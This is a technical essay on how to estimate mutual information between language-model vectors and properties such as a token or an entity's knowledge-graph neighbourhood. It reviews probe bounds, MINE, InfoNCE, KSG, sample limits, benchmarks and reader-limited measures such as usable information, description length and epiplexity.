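This bound assumes that every token in the vocabulary is equally common, which is far from true of real text. In an extreme case, one token makes up 90% of a text with a vocabulary of 50,000. A decoder that always predicts this token is right 90% of the time without using the vectors, yet the formula still gives 13.6 bits as the information in the vectors.

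Even with a valid bound, the curve for OPT couldn't show the true MI. Each token has its own embedding, so the MI between the input vectors and the token is already at its maximum. The improvement up to the middle layers must therefore come from the decoder. Wang and colleagues used a linear decoder, which can only weight and add the numbers in a vector. If later layers rearrange the vectors, it may do better or worse while the MI stays the same.

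The example of the four cities can reproduce the whole curve. Suppose each layer places the cities at different points on a line, and the decoder may cut the line only once, assigning one side to France and the other to Italy.

| Layer | Order of the cities on the line | Correct with the best cut | Lower bound from Fano's inequality | True MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Paris, Rome, Lyon, Milan | 3 of 4 | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |
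| Middle | Paris, Lyon, Rome, Milan | 4 of 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Late | Lyon, Milan, Paris, Rome | 3 of 4 | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |

Every layer gives the cities distinct representations, so the true MI is 1 bit at every layer. The lower bound rises and falls because it equals the true MI minus the information the decoder fails to extract. Pimentel and colleagues saw a similar gap when some of their estimates for BERT were lower than those for a context-free baseline, even though BERT's true MI cannot be lower than the baseline's.

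The decline in OPT's late layers could include some real loss of information. OPT uses ReLU and RoBERTa isn't decoder-only, so the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues covers neither model. But a large loss would require many different texts to share vectors, and the collision tests on other models found no sign of this. In GPT-2 Small, SIPIT takes only slightly longer on the last layer than on the first. OPT's late layers probably still contain the information about the current token, in a form that a linear decoder can't recover as well, although Wang and colleagues suggest that OPT discards it while shifting to predicting the next token.

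They also fine-tuned three models to make tokens easier to recover. OPT's accuracy at classifying news articles rose from 70.6% to 76%, and Mistral-7B got better at grouping scientific papers by topic, though from a very low starting point. They attribute the gains to higher MI, but MI can't rise in a model that already gives different inputs different representations. Fine-tuning may have made the existing information easier to extract, which could well help a classifier. Since they compared the fine-tuned models only with the originals, some of the improvement may also have come from the extra training on Wikipedia text.

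## Estimators and their tests on data with known mutual information

A researcher studying a real model doesn't have the true probabilities, only a sample of pairs, each containing an entity's vector x and its local graph g. Counting how often each pair occurs and putting the frequencies into the MI formula gives an unreliable estimate when all the vectors differ. Each vector then occurs with only one graph, so it appears to determine that graph. If the graphs all differ too, a sample of 1,000 pairs gives an estimate of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even when the vectors are random numbers.

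Practical estimators avoid this by relying on some regularity, for example that entities with nearby vectors tend to have similar graphs. Their estimates therefore depend on how the vectors are arranged, although MI itself does not.

### The bound from a classifier

The simplest estimator is a probe. Let T be a property with a limited number of values, such as a city's country, and R the vector. The probe reads a vector r and gives each value t a probability q(t|r). Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t|r) over pairs as they occur:

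H_q(T|R) = −E[log₂ q(t|r)]

Multiplying and dividing by the true probability p(t|r) inside the logarithm splits this into two parts:

H_q(T|R) = −E[log₂ p(t|r)] + E[log₂ (p(t|r) / q(t|r))]

The first part is the conditional entropy H(T|R). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones, averaged over the vectors. A divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(T|R), and subtracting both from H(T) gives

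I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) attributes this lower bound to David Barber and Felix Agakov. The bound is below the true MI by exactly the average KL divergence between the true conditional distribution and the probe's predicted one.

Suppose the four cities have separate vectors, so that the MI with the country is 1 bit. A probe gives the right country a probability of 0.9 for Paris, Lyon and Rome, but only 0.5 for Milan. Its cross-entropy is (3 × 0.15 + 1)/4 = 0.36 bits, so the lower bound on the MI is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 bits. The bound is 0.36 bits below the true MI because of the probe's error. If another probe gave the right country a probability of 0.1 every time, the bound would be −2.3 bits, which is correct but useless because MI is never negative.

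Computing the bound requires H(T). This is easy to find for countries, because the researcher decides how to sample the cities. Poole and colleagues note that one can still compare two representations when H(T) is unknown, because it cancels in the difference between their bounds. But the gap between the bound and the true MI can differ between representations. If two models both give every city its own vector, their true MI is equal, and any difference between the bounds comes from how well the vectors suit the probe. Some researchers respond by making the probe's limits part of the definition of information.

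### MINE and InfoNCE

A classifier is hard to use when the property is an entire local graph, because 1,000 entities may have 1,000 different graphs, and a new entity's graph usually matches none of them. Several estimators instead train a critic, a network that takes a vector and a graph and outputs a score f(x,g). The critic learns to distinguish true pairs from pairs made by shuffling. This approach uses the second form of MI, the divergence between the distributions of true and shuffled pairs.

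Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced the best-known estimator of this kind, MINE. It rests on an inequality by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan that holds for any critic with finite averages:

I(X;G) ≥ E_true[f(x,g)] − log₂ E_shuffled[2^f(x,g)]

The original uses natural logarithms and powers of e, so its result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The bound is exact when the critic's score is log₂ [p(x,g) / (p(x) p(g))] plus any constant.

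For the four cities, a critic might give a score of 1 when the country is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average score over true pairs is 1. Half of the shuffled pairs have the right country by chance, so the average of 2^score over shuffled pairs is ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25, whose base-2 logarithm is 0.32. The bound is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits. As the score for wrong pairs falls, the bound approaches 1 bit.

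Each training step draws a new batch of true pairs, makes mismatched pairs by reassigning the graphs at random, computes the right-hand side of the inequality from the batch, and adjusts the critic's weights to raise it. Training ends when this value stops rising, and the final value is the estimate. The batch average inside the logarithm biases the adjustments, so Belghazi and colleagues smooth this average over recent batches.

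The inequality guarantees a lower bound only for exact averages. Poole and colleagues point out that the value MINE computes from a sample is neither a lower nor an upper bound. For a fixed critic, this value tends to be too high because MINE subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which is on average lower than the logarithm of the true average.

InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, developed for training networks on speech, images and text, gives the critic a multiple-choice test. One takes a batch of K true pairs. For each vector, the critic gives a positive score s to all K graphs, only one of which belongs to that vector. The score of the right graph divided by the sum of all K scores is the probability that the critic assigns to the right answer. If L is the average of −log₂ of this probability, then

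I(X;G) ≥ log₂ K − L

The loss L cannot be negative, so the InfoNCE estimate is never more than log₂ K bits. A batch of 128 pairs limits it to 7 bits, and raising the limit to 20 bits would require a batch of about a million pairs. The critic scores every combination in a batch, so a batch that size would require about a trillion scores.

InfoNCE can also underestimate MI that is well below its limit. For the country of the four cities, where the MI is 1 bit, even a perfect critic averages 0.5 bits with batches of two, 0.78 with batches of four and 0.90 with batches of eight. The shortfall comes from batches in which the same country appears more than once, since the critic gives every "France" the same score for Paris.

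### Counting neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger proposed the KSG estimator in *Estimating Mutual Information*, long before MINE. It doesn't train a network, but it needs to measure distances between graphs as well as between vectors, so one first converts each local graph into numbers, for instance a row of zeros and ones that marks its neighbours.

One chooses a small number k, such as 3. The distance between two pairs is the distance between their vectors or between their graphs, whichever is larger. For each pair, one finds the distance ε to its kth nearest pair. One then counts how many other entities have a vector closer than ε, regardless of their graphs, and calls this n_x. The number with a graph closer than ε, regardless of their vectors, is n_g. With N pairs in total, the estimate in nats is

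I(X;G) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_g + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and k is 3. If vectors and graphs are unrelated, a pair with three neighbours that are close in both vector and graph might have about 50 that are close in vector and about 50 that are close in graph, and it contributes about 0 bits. If nearby vectors usually go with nearby graphs, the pair might have only 10 of each, and it contributes 4.5 bits.

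One could instead estimate the entropy of x, the entropy of g and their joint entropy, then combine them. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) explains that the errors of the three estimates would probably not cancel. KSG reduces this problem by using the same distance ε for all three. Kraskov and colleagues found in simulations that the KSG estimate is zero for independent variables, apart from random fluctuation.

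KSG assumes that the data are spread fairly evenly within each small neighbourhood. When two variables are strongly dependent, the points lie in a narrow band and much of each neighbourhood is empty. The number of samples that KSG needs then grows exponentially with the MI. KSG is also less accurate when the variables have many dimensions, because distances mix a few informative coordinates with many irrelevant ones. Belghazi and colleagues found that MINE and KSG were both nearly exact for two Gaussian variables, but that MINE was much more accurate when each variable had 20 dimensions.

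### What a sample can guarantee

In *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, Belghazi and colleagues also claimed that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) found an error in the proof. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true average. It applies the inequality as if MINE averaged the score f, but MINE averages an exponential of the score, which has a far larger range.

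McAllester and Stratos then proved a limit on any method that estimates MI from N samples and, for every possible distribution, has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding the true MI. If N is at least 50, the estimate will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability 96%, whatever the actual distribution. For 10,000 samples, this limit is about 34 bits.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. A random sample of 10,000 from a billion equally likely entities has a 95% chance of containing no repeats. A sample without repeats therefore can't rule out a population with just 30 bits of entropy, and MI can't exceed the entropy.

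A stricter limit of ln N nats applies to methods that give a guaranteed lower bound on the divergence between any two distributions and treat MI as a special case. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) derives this limit for two distributions known only from N samples each. For 10,000 samples, it is about 13 bits. Identifying one of a million equally likely entities takes about 20 bits, so such a method can't guarantee from 10,000 samples that the vectors identify the entities, even if they do. It would need about a million samples. The general limit of 34 bits doesn't rule out such a guarantee, but no theorem shows that a method can provide it.

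MINE gives no such guarantee and can exceed these limits, but its estimates then become erratic. Suppose each of a million entities has its own vector and its own local graph, so the true mutual information is about 20 bits, and suppose the critic is perfect. In the second average of the MINE formula, a shuffled pair counts as a million if its vector and graph match and as 0 otherwise. On average, one pair in a million matches, so the true average is 1. But a sample of 10,000 shuffled pairs contains no match 99% of the time, which makes the sample average 0 and the estimate infinite. With exactly one match, the sample average is 100 and the estimate is 20 − 6.6, or about 13 bits.

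Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that this happens generally. Even with a perfect critic, the variance of MINE over a large number n of shuffled pairs is at least about (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true MI in nats. Keeping the variance constant therefore requires doubling the number of samples for every additional bit of MI. With 10,000 samples and a true MI of 10 bits, the standard deviation is already at least about half a bit. Song and Ermon proposed an estimator, SMILE, that limits how much any one shuffled pair can contribute. This limit can add bias, but in one of their comparisons SMILE had a similar bias to NWJ, a close relative of MINE, and its variance was almost a hundred times smaller.

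### Assumptions that avoid the limits

The theorems apply to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. A justified assumption can make estimation much easier. For example, two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ share −½ log₂ (1 − ρ²) bits. Twenty independent pairs with ρ = 0.9 share about 20 × 1.2 = 24 bits. A researcher who knows the data have this form needs to estimate only the correlations, and 10,000 samples will usually give the MI to within about 0.1 bits.

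Knowing H(T) also helps, because a probe's cross-entropy is an average that one can estimate accurately on new examples, as long as the probe never gives the right answer an extremely low probability. If that probability is never below one in ten million, a standard inequality that McAllester and Stratos use puts the average over 10,000 examples within about 0.3 bits of the true cross-entropy, with 95% confidence. Subtracting the upper end of this range from a known H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, which could be as high as 20 bits if some probe predicts well enough.

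If H(T) is unknown, one can estimate that too. McAllester and Stratos fit one model to the first variable alone and another that predicts it from the second variable, and subtract the second model's cross-entropy from the first's. This difference of entropies isn't a bound in either direction, because both models make errors. They compared it with MINE, InfoNCE and others on 128 pairs of Gaussian variables, training each estimator for 3,000 steps with 128 new samples at every step. Converted to bits, the results were:

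| True MI | InfoNCE | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 49.9 | 150.3 |

Every estimator's settings were tuned using the true mutual information, so these results are best cases. MINE was often unstable. The models in the last column were Gaussian, like the data, which gave them an advantage, but logistic models did almost as well. On real text, the difference of entropies gave an estimate of 55 bits for English sentences paired with their German translations. For sentences paired with the wrong translations, where the true value is zero, it gave −2.6 bits.

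### Benchmarks with known answers

Developers have mostly tested MI estimators on Gaussian data. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) built a more varied benchmark. They started from distributions whose MI can be calculated from a formula, then stretched, bent or twisted the data with injective functions, which preserve MI. The benchmark has forty tasks, in which each variable has 1 to 25 dimensions and the MI is at most 2 nats, or 2.9 bits. They tested nine estimators, including MINE, InfoNCE and KSG, on 10,000 points per task.

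Most estimators did well on one-dimensional and Gaussian data. KSG underestimated the MI when only two coordinates of each variable carried information and the rest were noise. Its estimate was about 70% of the true MI with five dimensions per variable and 10% with 25, while the neural estimators remained stable. All the estimators had difficulty with Student distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian, and shortening the tails of these distributions helped only partly.

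The neural estimators also became inaccurate at different levels of MI depending on the shape of the data. On three-dimensional Gaussian data, they were accurate up to about 5 nats (7 bits). Czyż and colleagues then twisted the same data into a spiral by rotating each point around the origin through an angle that grew with the point's distance from it. This doesn't change the MI, but the estimates became inaccurate at 2 nats.

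Two language models with the same MI can arrange their vectors differently, and an estimator is likely to give a higher value to the model with the simpler arrangement. Czyż and colleagues warn against relying on MI estimates when a comparison has to be unaffected by transformations that change the arrangement but not the MI.

Language model vectors may have thousands of dimensions, far more than a benchmark with 25. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, argue that the number of dimensions matters less than the number of hidden variables through which the two sides are related. They tested their procedure themselves, in some cases on two sets of 500 numbers related through 10 hidden variables. It gave reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples, fewer than the number of dimensions. It also handled all forty tasks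 from *Beyond Normal*, where it was the only method to report confidence intervals and flag unreliable results.

Estimators can be inaccurate even under favourable conditions. Abdelaleem and colleagues passed variables with only 10 dimensions through fixed random networks, making their relation strongly nonlinear. All the estimators then underestimated the mutual information, although they received new data at every training step. It is unclear whether the vectors and local graphs of a knowledge graph are related through a few hidden variables in a form simple enough for a critic to learn. Random vectors certainly aren't related to local graphs in this way, because the vectors of some entities carry no information about the graphs of others.

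Other recent work tries to estimate higher MI values. *InfoBridge* (2025) tested estimators on variables with 20 to 160 dimensions each and true MI from 10 to 80, using 100,000 samples for training and 10,000 for testing. MINE and InfoNCE did not recover the high values. The paper's new method, which trains a generative model instead of a critic, came closest, though these were again its developers' own tests. Abdelaleem and colleagues object that elaborate estimators usually need more data, and found several of them unreliable with fewer samples than dimensions. Sliced mutual information is an alternative that averages MI over low-dimensional projections of the data, but it is a different quantity from MI.

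Some benchmarks use real text and images. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) describes a method that pairs items at random from the same class. For example, one could pair film reviews so that both are positive or both negative. The MI is 1 bit if the two classes are equally common and the paired reviews clearly reveal their class but share nothing else. According to the paper, this tests only whether an estimator can classify. An estimator could pass and still fail on local graphs, where the information is spread over many facts.

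Song and Ermon tested estimators on real images, where the true MI is unknown, by checking three properties that any correct estimator must have: the estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not rise when the data are processed, and should double for two independent copies of the same problem. They estimated the MI between an image and its top rows, using handwritten digits and small photographs. MINE failed the processing test on the digits. MINE, InfoNCE and SMILE all failed the doubling test unless very few rows were visible. With many rows, the estimate for two images was about the same as for one.

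Failing the doubling test is a serious flaw in an estimator used to measure knowledge. If birthplaces and professions were independent, the estimator might give nearly the same value to a model that encoded both as to one that encoded only birthplaces. By contrast, an estimator that was always 30% too low would still rank models correctly.

### Testing a critic on its training data

A critic with enough parameters can memorise its training pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of vectors and graphs with no relation between them, so the true MI is 0. The critic learns to give each of the 1,000 true pairs a score of F and every other combination a score of 0. If the shuffled pairs happen to include no true pairs, the MINE formula gives F − log₂ 1 = F, which can grow without limit. Averaging over all million combinations, including the 1,000 true ones, instead gives an estimate that approaches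 log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, as F grows. On new pairs, the same critic scores every combination 0, so the estimate is 0.

A classifier has the same problem. A probe that memorises the countries of random city vectors has a cross-entropy near 0 on its training cities, so the bound rises to nearly H(T). The bound is a true lower bound only if the averages are over the whole population, and the training cities are a misleading sample because the probe was fitted to them.

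For knowledge graphs, however, 10 bits may be the correct answer. Suppose the 1,000 entities are the entire graph, all their local graphs differ, and each entity has a fixed random vector. As with the random vectors for the four cities, the MI then equals the entropy of the local graph, which is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so the memorising critic's estimate is correct. The correct answer is 0 only for a larger population in which every new entity gets a new random vector.

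Testing the critic on entities it has not seen shows whether the relation between vector and graph for some entities also holds for others, which the exact MI of a finite graph does not show. With random vectors it doesn't hold, so the estimate should be about 0, even though the exact MI is 10 bits. If a model places French cities near each other, a critic that has learned from Paris and Lyon may recognise Marseille as French. Held-out tests can distinguish this model from one with random vectors only because both estimates are allowed to fall below the exact MI.

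A smaller critic memorises less but may miss a complicated relation. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) describes this trade-off, in which a richer critic can come closer to the true value but its error from a limited sample is harder to control. A common compromise is to use a large critic and stop training when its estimate on separate validation entities stops improving. The final estimate should come from a third set of entities, because the best validation estimate is partly due to chance.

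Many published tests avoid the problem by generating new data at every training step. Abdelaleem and colleagues consider such tests too optimistic. A researcher with a knowledge graph can't generate new data this way, because the graph has a fixed number of entities.

### Checks to report

A careful study should state which entities it sampled and how often, the entropy of their local graphs, and the numbers of training and test entities. It should split the data by entity, so that two names for Paris don't fall in different sets, and report the estimates for both sets. A training estimate of 9 bits with a test estimate of 1 bit suggests memorisation. For InfoNCE, the study should also give the batch size, because an estimate of 6.9 bits from batches of 128 probably reflects the 7-bit limit for that batch size.

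Another test is to shuffle the graphs among the entities and retrain the whole estimator. The correct estimate for new entities is then close to zero, so the distance from zero roughly indicates the error. If the shuffled data give −2.6 bits, as the mismatched translations did for McAllester and Stratos, a difference of 1 bit between two models means little.

Shuffled data test the estimator only where the true MI is zero. To test it near its estimate for the real data, one can simulate data with the same number of samples and dimensions and a known MI of about that size. Accuracy at 2 bits is weak evidence that an estimate of 8 bits is correct. The simulated data should also include complicated relations between the variables, because MI is unusually easy to estimate for Gaussian data.

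Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on smaller subsets of the data. If the estimate changes steadily as the sample grows, the full sample is probably still too small, though one can sometimes extrapolate to larger samples. Repeating the training with different random starting weights shows how much of a difference between two models could be due to chance.

Two further checks concern the arrangement of the vectors. The first is to apply an injective function to them, such as rescaling some coordinates, and see whether the ranking of the models changes. The second is to run the estimator on an untrained copy of the network. Training normally leaves the exact MI unchanged, so a higher estimate for the trained network means either that training made the graph easier for that estimator to predict or that the difference is an estimation error.

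## Measures of the information a limited reader can extract

The theorem that language models lose none of the information in their input concerns an ideal reader, who knows the true joint probabilities and has unlimited time to compute. Some researchers accept the theorem and conclude that MI is the wrong quantity to estimate. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of a function that assigns each sentence its own whole number. The number has the same MI with any grammatical property as BERT's vectors for the sentence, but BERT's vectors are far more useful. They instead define information so that it depends on the reader's limits.

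### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. A predictor f takes a vector r and gives each value t of the property T a probability f[r](t). It can also make a prediction without any vector, which they write as ∅. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest cross-entropy that the family can reach:

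H_V(T|R) = inf E[−log₂ f[r](t)], over all f in V

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound, because the family may approach the lowest value without reaching it. Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction that the vector brings:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T|∅) − H_V(T|R)

The family V must let a predictor ignore the vector, so usable information is never negative. It is zero when R and T are independent. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals MI. If V contains only linear predictions of a numerical property with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information is proportional to the coefficient of determination (R²), the share of the property's variance that the prediction explains.

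In practice, one estimates usable information with a probe, in the same way as the classifier bound on MI. Any information the probe misses is an error when estimating MI, but when estimating usable information, the error is only the difference between this probe and the best one in its family. That difference can still matter. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that training is not guaranteed to find the best member of a family as large as that of language models.

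Xu and colleagues also prove that an estimate from a sample is probably close to the true usable information if the family is simple and its log-probabilities stay within fixed limits. For typical families, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples. Estimates of MI have no comparable guarantee without assumptions about the data.

Usable information lacks two properties of MI. First, processing can increase it, which the data-processing inequality rules out for MI. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same MI with the message's topic, but an ordinary reader can predict the topic only after decryption. Second, usable information is not symmetric. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is, as far as anyone knows, hard. For a reader limited to fast algorithms, the primes therefore carry far more usable information about the product than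 the product does about the primes.

### Four cities on a square

Suppose a model represents each of the four cities with two numbers, which place it at a different corner of a square. The two cities in each country are at opposite corners in one arrangement and at adjacent corners in the other.

| City | Country | Diagonal arrangement | Side arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | France | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
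| Lyon | France | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Rome | Italy | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Milan | Italy | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

The four vectors are distinct in each arrangement, so their MI with the country is 1 bit in both. A linear classifier computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and assigns France the probability 1/(1 + 2^−s). Its log loss in bits is log₂(1 + 2^−s) for a French city and log₂(1 + 2^s) for an Italian one.

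In the diagonal arrangement, Paris and Lyon have opposite coordinates, so their scores average b whatever the weights are. Rome's and Milan's scores also average b. Both cost curves are convex, which means that the average cost of two cities is at least the cost at their average score. The cross-entropy is therefore at least

½ [log₂(1 + 2^−b) + log₂(1 + 2^b)]

This expression is lowest at b = 0, where it equals 1 bit. The country's entropy is also 1 bit, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. In the side arrangement, the score 5x₂ reduces the cross-entropy to 0.04 bits, and larger weights bring it arbitrarily close to 0, so the linearly usable information is the full 1 bit.

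Replacing x₂ with x₁x₂ turns the diagonal arrangement into the side arrangement. This function is injective, so the MI stays at 1 bit while the usable information rises from 0 bits to 1. A network can therefore increase usable information by rearranging its input, but it cannot increase MI this way.

However, the amount of information extracted depends on exactly which predictors the family includes. A straight line can separate Paris from the other three cities in the diagonal arrangement. A predictor that could assign any probability on each side of the line would give France a probability of 1 on Paris's side and 1/3 on the other. It would extract 0.31 bits from the same four points.

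The number of dimensions matters even more. If each city has three numbers instead of two, and the four points don't lie in one plane, a plane can separate any two of them from the other two. Four such random vectors have 1 bit of linearly usable information about the true countries, and also 1 bit about the false graph that swaps Lyon and Rome. A linear classifier can likewise assign any labels to 1,000 entities with random vectors of 4,096 numbers. For a finite graph and long vectors, restricting the probe to linear functions therefore doesn't exclude random vectors, and one also has to limit how many of the entities the probe learns from.

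### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how accurately a probe predicts labels and how much effort it needs. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The better Bob can predict a label from its vector, the fewer bits Alice needs.

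Their online code works as follows. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its random starting weights and its training method. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on these labels. Alice uses its predictions to encode the labels up to 0.2% of the data, at −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave each correct label. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and Alice encodes the labels up to 0.4%. The blocks keep growing until she has sent everything. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples, the total length is

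L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels of the next block | their vectors)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. A probe that learns from few examples soon makes the later labels cheap to send, so the code is short.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 cities, each equally likely to be French or Italian. The vectors group the cities by country, and after 20 cities the probe gives the right country a probability of 0.99 for each new one. The first 20 labels take 20 bits to send and the other 980 take about 14, for a total of about 34 bits. With random vectors, the labels already sent don't help predict the next one, so the code takes about 1,000 bits, and more if the probe is overconfident. The MI between the vector and the country is about 1 bit for both sets of vectors.

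Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of context-free word vectors and two layers above it. In their first experiment, they compared real part-of-speech tags with a control task devised by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, which gives each word a random tag that a probe can only memorise. On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). But the description length was much greater for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173. When they varied the size and depth of the probe, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight of ten settings, while the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

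They also used a second code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly and removes neurons that take more bits to send than they save in encoding the tags. The probe began with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. For the real tags, 33 to 75 neurons remained in each layer, compared with 137 to 481 for the random tags.

The random models in this experiment have ELMo's trained word vectors but random weights above them. The table gives online code lengths in kilobits, and its last two columns are for the first layer above the word vectors.

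| Property | Word vectors alone | Random layers | Trained layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase type | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Grammatical relation | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Semantic role | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 |

The trained layers give the shortest code for every property, but the random layers achieve 62% of the trained layers' saving for parts of speech and 68% for grammatical relations, compared with 12% for phrase types. Random layers still mix in information from neighbouring words, which is often enough to resolve an ambiguous word. So even on this measure, a good score for a trained model isn't evidence of learning until one subtracts the score of an untrained model.

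Voita and Titov argue that accuracy hides the difference between trained and random models. This is partly an effect of scale, since accuracies of 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one on parts of speech look similar, even though the random model makes nearly twice as many errors. Its description length is only about 50% greater. The control task is stronger evidence for using description length, because accuracy often gives the wrong order there.

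### Bayesian mutual information

A description length keeps growing as one adds examples, so it has no natural limit that one could compare with MI. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, propose a measure that does. They consider an agent with prior beliefs about how the vector R relates to the property T, who updates those beliefs on a dataset d. Bayesian mutual information is

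I_θ(R → T | d) = H_θ(T | d) − H_θ(T | R, d)

The first term is the agent's cross-entropy without the vector, and the second is its cross-entropy with the vector. Both averages use the true frequencies, so the agent gets no credit for being confident when it is wrong.

The measure can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but the agent believes the second matches the first with probability 2/3. Without seeing the first coin, the agent gives each outcome of the second a probability of 1/2, so its log loss is 1 bit. After seeing it, the agent's average log loss is ½ × 0.585 + ½ × 1.585 = 1.085 bits. The first coin therefore gives this agent −0.085 bits of information about the second.

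Processing can also increase Bayesian MI, since a function that makes a pattern easier to learn helps an agent with limited data. As the data grow, and under some technical conditions, Bayesian MI approaches the true MI if the agent's beliefs allow for the true distribution. Otherwise, it approaches the usable information for the family of predictors the agent considers possible.

Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using anywhere from one example to a full collection of annotated sentences. Two of their representations give each word a fixed vector regardless of context: fastText, which learns its vectors from text, and a representation that assigns them at random. Each word has its own vector in both, so both have the same MI with the word's part of speech. But the probes needed far fewer examples to extract information from fastText, and with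 the random vectors they approached the same level only slowly. The amount of information extracted at each training size therefore distinguishes learned vectors from random ones, which exact MI can't do.

When very few examples were available for labelling grammatical relations in English, Bayesian MI was negative for the vectors of BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, but positive for fastText's. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting, which is easier with long vectors. Their probes may have exaggerated the effect because they used only the most probable set of weights, whereas a fully Bayesian agent would average over all plausible weights. With plenty of English data, ALBERT was ahead. The ranking can therefore reverse as the dataset grows, so a study should report Bayesian MI across dataset sizes.

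### Epiplexity

A recent proposal separates what a limited reader can learn from what still looks random to that reader. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all programs P that assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term, called epiplexity, is the length of the program in bits. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, is the number of bits needed to encode the data using that program.

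Time-bounded entropy can be much higher than Shannon entropy, as it is for the output of a good pseudorandom generator. If the generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits, the output has only 128 bits of Shannon entropy. A reader without time to search for the seed can't predict the output, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Its epiplexity is close to zero, because this reader can't learn any pattern from it.

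Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells looks after 48 steps of a simple rule. The first row determines the final row, so the final row's conditional entropy given the first is 0 for every rule. But the models learned rule 15 almost at once, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as training continued. Of the three, only rule 54 had high epiplexity.

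Finzi and colleagues' simpler estimate, which they regard as a heuristic, adds up how far the loss at each training step was above the final loss. A more rigorous method took 2 to 10 times as long and typically gave values several times lower, though the two methods mostly ranked datasets similarly. Voita and Titov had earlier divided the online code in much the same way as the simpler estimate does, to find the part due to the probe itself.

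Epiplexity is a property of data, and Finzi and colleagues used it to compare datasets, not the vectors of different models. They also define a conditional version for predicting one variable from another, which one could apply to vectors and graphs. If 1,000 city vectors are grouped by country, a short program can predict the countries from the vectors, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are low. If the vectors are random, a program could store a table of the countries, but the table would take as many bits as it saved. The best program therefore ignores the vectors, and epiplexity is low again, but the time-bounded entropy is about 1,000 bits. Epiplexity alone would not distinguish the two cases.

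### What a vector adds to a baseline

For an unlimited reader, the information that a vector adds to a baseline computed from it is the difference between two MI values. For a limited reader, this subtraction can fail, because the reader may not be able to recompute the baseline from the vector. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes parts of speech only where the word doesn't determine them. Few words are ambiguous, so a probe on this representation does worse than a probe on the words alone. Subtraction therefore gives a negative result, even though the representation contains exactly the part-of-speech information that the words lack.

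Their method, conditional probing, gives the baseline B to both probes. One probe reads B together with the vector R, and the other reads B together with a row of zeros. The difference in their performance estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R)

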